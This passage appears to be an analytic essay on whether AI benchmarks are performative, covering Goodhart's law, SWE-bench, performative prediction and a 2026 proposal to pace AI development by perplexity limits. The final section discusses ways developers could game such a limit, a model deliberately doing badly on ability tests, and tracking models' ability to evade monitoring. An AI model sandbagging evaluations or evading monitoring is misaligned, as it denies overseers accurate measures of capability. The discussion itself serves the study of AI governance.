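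Goodhart's law fits the findings better here, though ImageNet is an important exception. Its ranking barely changed under years of intense pressure, apparently because competitors usually trained on the same photographs. Rankings of language models shift when evaluators give every model the same preparation, and a developer can move up Arena's ranking by testing many variants and publishing the best. These findings fit the model of divided effort, in which the ranking becomes inaccurate when some developers practise for the test and others don't.

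### Progress as the field defines it

The Barnesian account best fits the claim that AI advances by getting better at benchmark tasks. This is partly a claim about what researchers do and what they accept as an achievement. People can make such a claim true by acting on it, just as they make a metal disc into money by treating it as money.

This account would have described AI research poorly in 1985, when funding depended largely on the reputations of a few laboratories. By 2018 the field had changed enough that the account fit fairly well. According to Koch and Peterson, a top score had become necessary for acceptance at the main conferences, and papers had replaced learning curves with tables of final scores.

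The use of benchmarks is also specifically linked to this change, as spreading was to option prices. Funders paid for work that scored well, reviewers asked for comparisons with the best model, and researchers who wanted to publish supplied them. Cheap graphics cards don't explain why reviewers came to expect a table of scores, though they might have made deep learning dominant under any system of evaluation. We can therefore be fairly confident that benchmarks were Barnesian in their effect on the field's working idea of progress. The main doubt is that we have the history of only one field and can't compare it with what would have happened without benchmarks.

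This verdict doesn't extend to the stronger claim, which Raji and colleagues attack, that getting better at such tasks leads to generally capable AI. Researchers can agree on what counts as progress, but whether a model is capable doesn't depend on their agreement. Evidence from mathematics gives the stronger claim some support, but the question remains open for work whose results are harder to check.

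Kalaitzidis describes a problem called circularity, in which the target itself changes, whereas Goodhart's law assumes a stable target that a proxy stops tracking. Researchers build systems that do well on tests of reasoning, get used to calling what those systems do "reasoning", and write the next tests to fit that usage. The concept gradually loses whatever the tests left out.

If that happened, scores would match the construct better than before, but only because researchers had narrowed the construct. This would look like Barnesian convergence even though no model had become more like the original depiction. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to keep the old definition and check new models against it. Suppose that in 2020 they had defined reasoning as solving unfamiliar problems and noticing when a problem has no solution. Scores on a test made only of solvable problems could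 correlate more and more closely with what later researchers called "reasoning", without measuring whether models notice that a problem has no solution.

Companies have presented LiveCodeBench as a test of coding, of reasoning and even of cost-efficiency, which is some evidence that the labels are loose. But a loose label in an advertisement doesn't show that the underlying concept has changed to match the test. Kalaitzidis also argues that research guided by such tests has a ceiling that researchers can't see from inside. He would consider his method refuted if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in truly new conditions at least as well as tests designed by that method. Nobody has run this comparison. The solutions to open mathematics problems are at least weak evidence against a ceiling, since the problems were new and the models had been developed through years of ordinary benchmarking.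 But they provide little evidence about learning from the environment, which is the paper's example.

### One benchmark with two effects

Since these claims are about different things, one benchmark can be Barnesian for the field and Goodhartian for its construct. SWE-bench comes close to being both. It depicts software engineering as fixing reported bugs until a project's tests pass. Researchers adopted that format for their training collections, and developers reported SWE-bench Verified scores with almost every major release, so research on coding agents came to resemble that picture more closely. Meanwhile, the scores became a worse guide to programming ability as models learned some of the published fixes.

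The two effects can reinforce each other. The more researchers accept a test as the measure of progress, the more a developer gains by raising its score in ways that don't improve the model. But the second effect can also end the first. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified when it judged the scores uninformative, and later withdrew its support for the replacement. But the practice of testing agents on software tasks continued. The Barnesian effect therefore seems to apply to the general format more than to any particular dataset, and it lasts only as long as people find it useful to act on the results.

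### Benchmarks as specifications

A simpler explanation doesn't need performativity. Perhaps a benchmark is just a specification, and models match it because researchers designed them to. If a city asks for a bridge that can carry 40 tonnes and engineers build one, nobody calls the request a self-fulfilling prophecy.

An example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe helps separate the two readings. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopping list, the man has bought the wrong things and should change what is in the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the detective should correct the record. A specification works like the shopping list, and a description works like the detective's record.

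Developers mostly treat benchmarks as lists of abilities to train into their models. When a model does badly on a coding test, they train it further. But when reviewers found that tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct fixes, OpenAI blamed the benchmark and abandoned it. That response makes sense only if the scores were supposed to measure how well models program beyond the test.

Most people outside the laboratories, such as buyers, shareholders and regulators, use scores as descriptions of a model. A regulator who learns that a model answered a benchmark's questions correctly still needs to know what else it can do.

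The specification reading therefore explains how developers raise scores but leaves open whether the scores mean what other people think they mean. It also competes with the Barnesian account less directly than it seems to, because MacKenzie's definition doesn't exclude people deliberately making the world match a depiction. If a benchmark described mathematical reasoning accurately and engineers built models to match that description, the result would be both design and Barnesian performativity.

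Treating a benchmark as a specification is most useful for explaining some failures more clearly. The fixes that maintainers rejected had passed the tests, which was all the specification required, but the maintainers wanted more. In terms of Goodhart's law, this is a proxy failing under pressure, while an engineer would call the specification incomplete and write a longer one. That works when people can list what they want, but it works less well for "good at reasoning", because nobody has a complete list of what that includes.

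### Whether any test would have done as well

MacKenzie argued that a badly wrong option formula could not have lasted, because traders using it would have lost money. We can similarly ask how much the content of a benchmark matters.

The choice of task must matter to some extent. If ImageNet's creators had given every photograph a random label, a large network could have memorised the training set, but no method would have beaten chance on the held-out photographs, and researchers would have had no winners to imitate. If the task had been to predict whether a photograph's file size was an odd number of bytes, even a method that succeeded would have impressed few funders, and the skill would have been useless elsewhere. A benchmark needs a pattern that models can learn and that somebody cares about.

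Within those limits, the choice of dataset may matter little for comparing methods. Salaudeen and Hardt found that algorithms which had improved results on ImageNet brought similar improvements on ImageNot, a different dataset. If a second test ranks methods in roughly the same order, the first test probably measured that order rather than creating it. This counts against a Barnesian reading of ImageNet's ranking. The finding is weaker evidence about the direction of research, because the algorithms in the study had already succeeded on ImageNet. Nobody knows which methods researchers would have invented if they had spent those years on a different dataset.

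The choice of test matters a great deal for the abilities of a particular model, as Apple's experiment showed. It seems to matter less for the field's acceptance of benchmarks as such. Researchers adopted several influential datasets largely because they were available, and quite different tests could probably have played the same part. The Barnesian case is strongest for this general acceptance, which is also the effect that depends least on what a particular test contains.

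### A weaker meaning of "performative"

Computer scientists use "performative" more broadly than MacKenzie does. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which Hardt wrote with Juan Perdomo and two other colleagues, starts from the idea that deploying a predictive model can change the data it has to predict. If $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data after people have reacted to that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the same for every $\theta$.

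If it doesn't, a model can become outdated as soon as anyone uses it. Its owner retrains it on the new data, people react to the new version, and the owner has to retrain again. This stops if the model is performatively stable, which means that

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

Here $Z$ is an example drawn from the data and $\ell$ is the loss, or penalty for a wrong prediction. The formula describes a model with the lowest expected loss on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data can't improve it. This differs from performative optimality, which means choosing the $\theta$ with the lowest loss after allowing for how people would react to each alternative.

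A stable model can still be a bad one. Suppose 100 people apply for loans and half of them would repay. Among those who would repay, 45 have savings, compared with 5 of those who would default. A lender who approves everyone with savings and refuses everyone else makes the right decision for 90 applicants. Applicants then learn about the rule, and 25 of those who would default borrow money for a day to appear to have savings. The lender now approves 45 people who would repay and 30 who would default, refuses 5 who would repay and 20 who would default, and is right about only 65. But the rule is stable because the lender can't do better with this information. Most applicants who show savings would still repay, and most who don't would still default.

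This is a clear case of Goodhart's law. It is also performative in the computer scientists' sense, which covers any prediction that changes the outcome, in whatever direction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the example of customers who game a credit model. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) uses a disease forecast that leads governments to act against the spread.

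For benchmarks, the test's scoring rule corresponds to the deployed model, and the AI models that developers build in response correspond to the applicants. Benchmarks are performative because developers react to them. A benchmark whose correlation with ability had fallen from 0.8 to 0.5 could still be stable, provided that no other available way of scoring the same answers would predict ability better. A Barnesian claim requires more, because scores would have to track ability better than they did earlier and better than they would have if nobody had aimed at the test. We therefore can't use evidence that benchmarks are performative in the weaker sense to decide between Barnes and Goodhart.

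### Steering AI for science

Even a benchmark that stays valid can push research in an unwelcome direction. In *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science*, Spelda and Stritecky (2026) discuss AI models that help scientists do research. They treat public benchmarks as performative feedback, through which scientists tell developers what help they want. Developers then improve their models on the benchmark problems, so the sciences that supply influential benchmarks get better assistants than the others.

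Spelda and Stritecky argue that formal methods can keep mismatches between what scientists ask for and what models can do close to the achievable minimum, but can't guarantee that science will speed up evenly or stay varied. They therefore want reviewers who choose problems for an important benchmark to consider where the problems will steer AI as well as whether they are valid. They mainly suggest keeping benchmarks diverse by making sure that a model's scores on existing evaluations don't easily predict its score on a new one.

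If ten existing tests already predict scores on a new chemistry test to within a point, the new test may give developers little reason to do anything different. But unpredictable scores are useful only if the test is also reliable. Existing benchmarks could not predict a model's score for guessing coin tosses, for example, and nobody would learn anything from that score. Similarly, some tests may look distinctive mainly because certain models were not trained for their unfamiliar formats.

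Two tests can also rank current models in the same order but encourage different work in the future. A chemistry test and a geology test might give almost identical rankings because larger models do better on both. But if developers then trained specifically for the chemistry test, the gains might help only chemists. Correlations between existing scores therefore can't show where a benchmark would steer AI. To find that out, researchers would have to train models for the benchmark and see what else improves, as Apple's researchers did on a small scale.

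### A limit based on perplexity

A proposal from November 2026 could become a new test of these accounts. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For a text of $T$ tokens, $x_1, \dots, x_T$, its logarithm is

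$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's own test data. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go past each one until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

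In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want safeguards in place before each increase in capability and suggest perplexity as the measure.

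Log-perplexity has become topical because it is now falling quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out data from the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small.

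On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and called perplexity an excellent research tool, but gave three drawbacks of using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets them out with figures:

- Perplexity misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of ability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and would hit a limit sooner, yet it scores 137 and o3 scores 149.
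- Developers could make the figure look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit at almost no cost.
- A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries more risk that models will depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of the second problem. A model that can never produce the letter Z gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but might miss a subtler one or find it hard to say whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

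Even honestly reported figures may not be comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models give a document the same probability, with a total loss of 900. If one splits the document into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their log-perplexities are 0.69 and 0.50, although they predict the document equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this particular problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared test set.

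Under a limit, developers want their models to look worse on the measure than they are, which is the opposite of what they want on a leaderboard. Customers would still pay for ability. The accounts predict different results in this case.

| Account | Prediction if developers adopt the limit |
|---|---|
| Barnesian performativity | Developers organise their work around perplexity, and ability becomes more closely tied to it. Models with the same perplexity improve more slowly than they do now. |
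| Goodhart's law | Perplexity stays within the limit but becomes a worse guide to ability. Models with the same perplexity improve faster than they do now. |
| Specification | Developers meet the limit as written. What happens to ability depends on what else the rules cover. |

Kaplan in effect predicts counterperformativity. The case for the limit rests partly on Pachocki's view that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text. If companies responded to the limit by looking for new abilities in reinforcement learning, that view would become less true because people had acted on it.

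This seems more likely than the Barnesian outcome if perplexity is the only limit, because companies could keep improving their products by other means and would lose customers if they didn't. The prediction is less certain if the agreement includes independent audits and the "other measurements" that Pachocki mentions. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Those measures cover more, but companies would have an incentive to distort them too. For example, a company would have a reason to let its model do badly on a test of overall ability if a high score could halt its work.

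Ability at a given perplexity is already rising without a limit on perplexity, so a fair comparison would need a baseline. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that this ability rises about half as fast as the best open-weight models improve overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading commercial models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Continued improvement at that rate would not show that the limit had failed as Goodhart's law predicts, because ability was already rising that fast before the limit. A clear acceleration would support Goodhart's law and a clear slowdown would support the Barnesian account, provided that computing power and research spending had not changed much.

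Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit. They expect developers and auditors to amend it as they find its weaknesses, and think even a temporary delay would be worthwhile. They worry more about training methods that companies discover during the delay but don't use, because a company that later broke the agreement could apply them all at once. Perplexity might then have been an accurate measure throughout the delay but a poor guide to how quickly models would improve afterwards.
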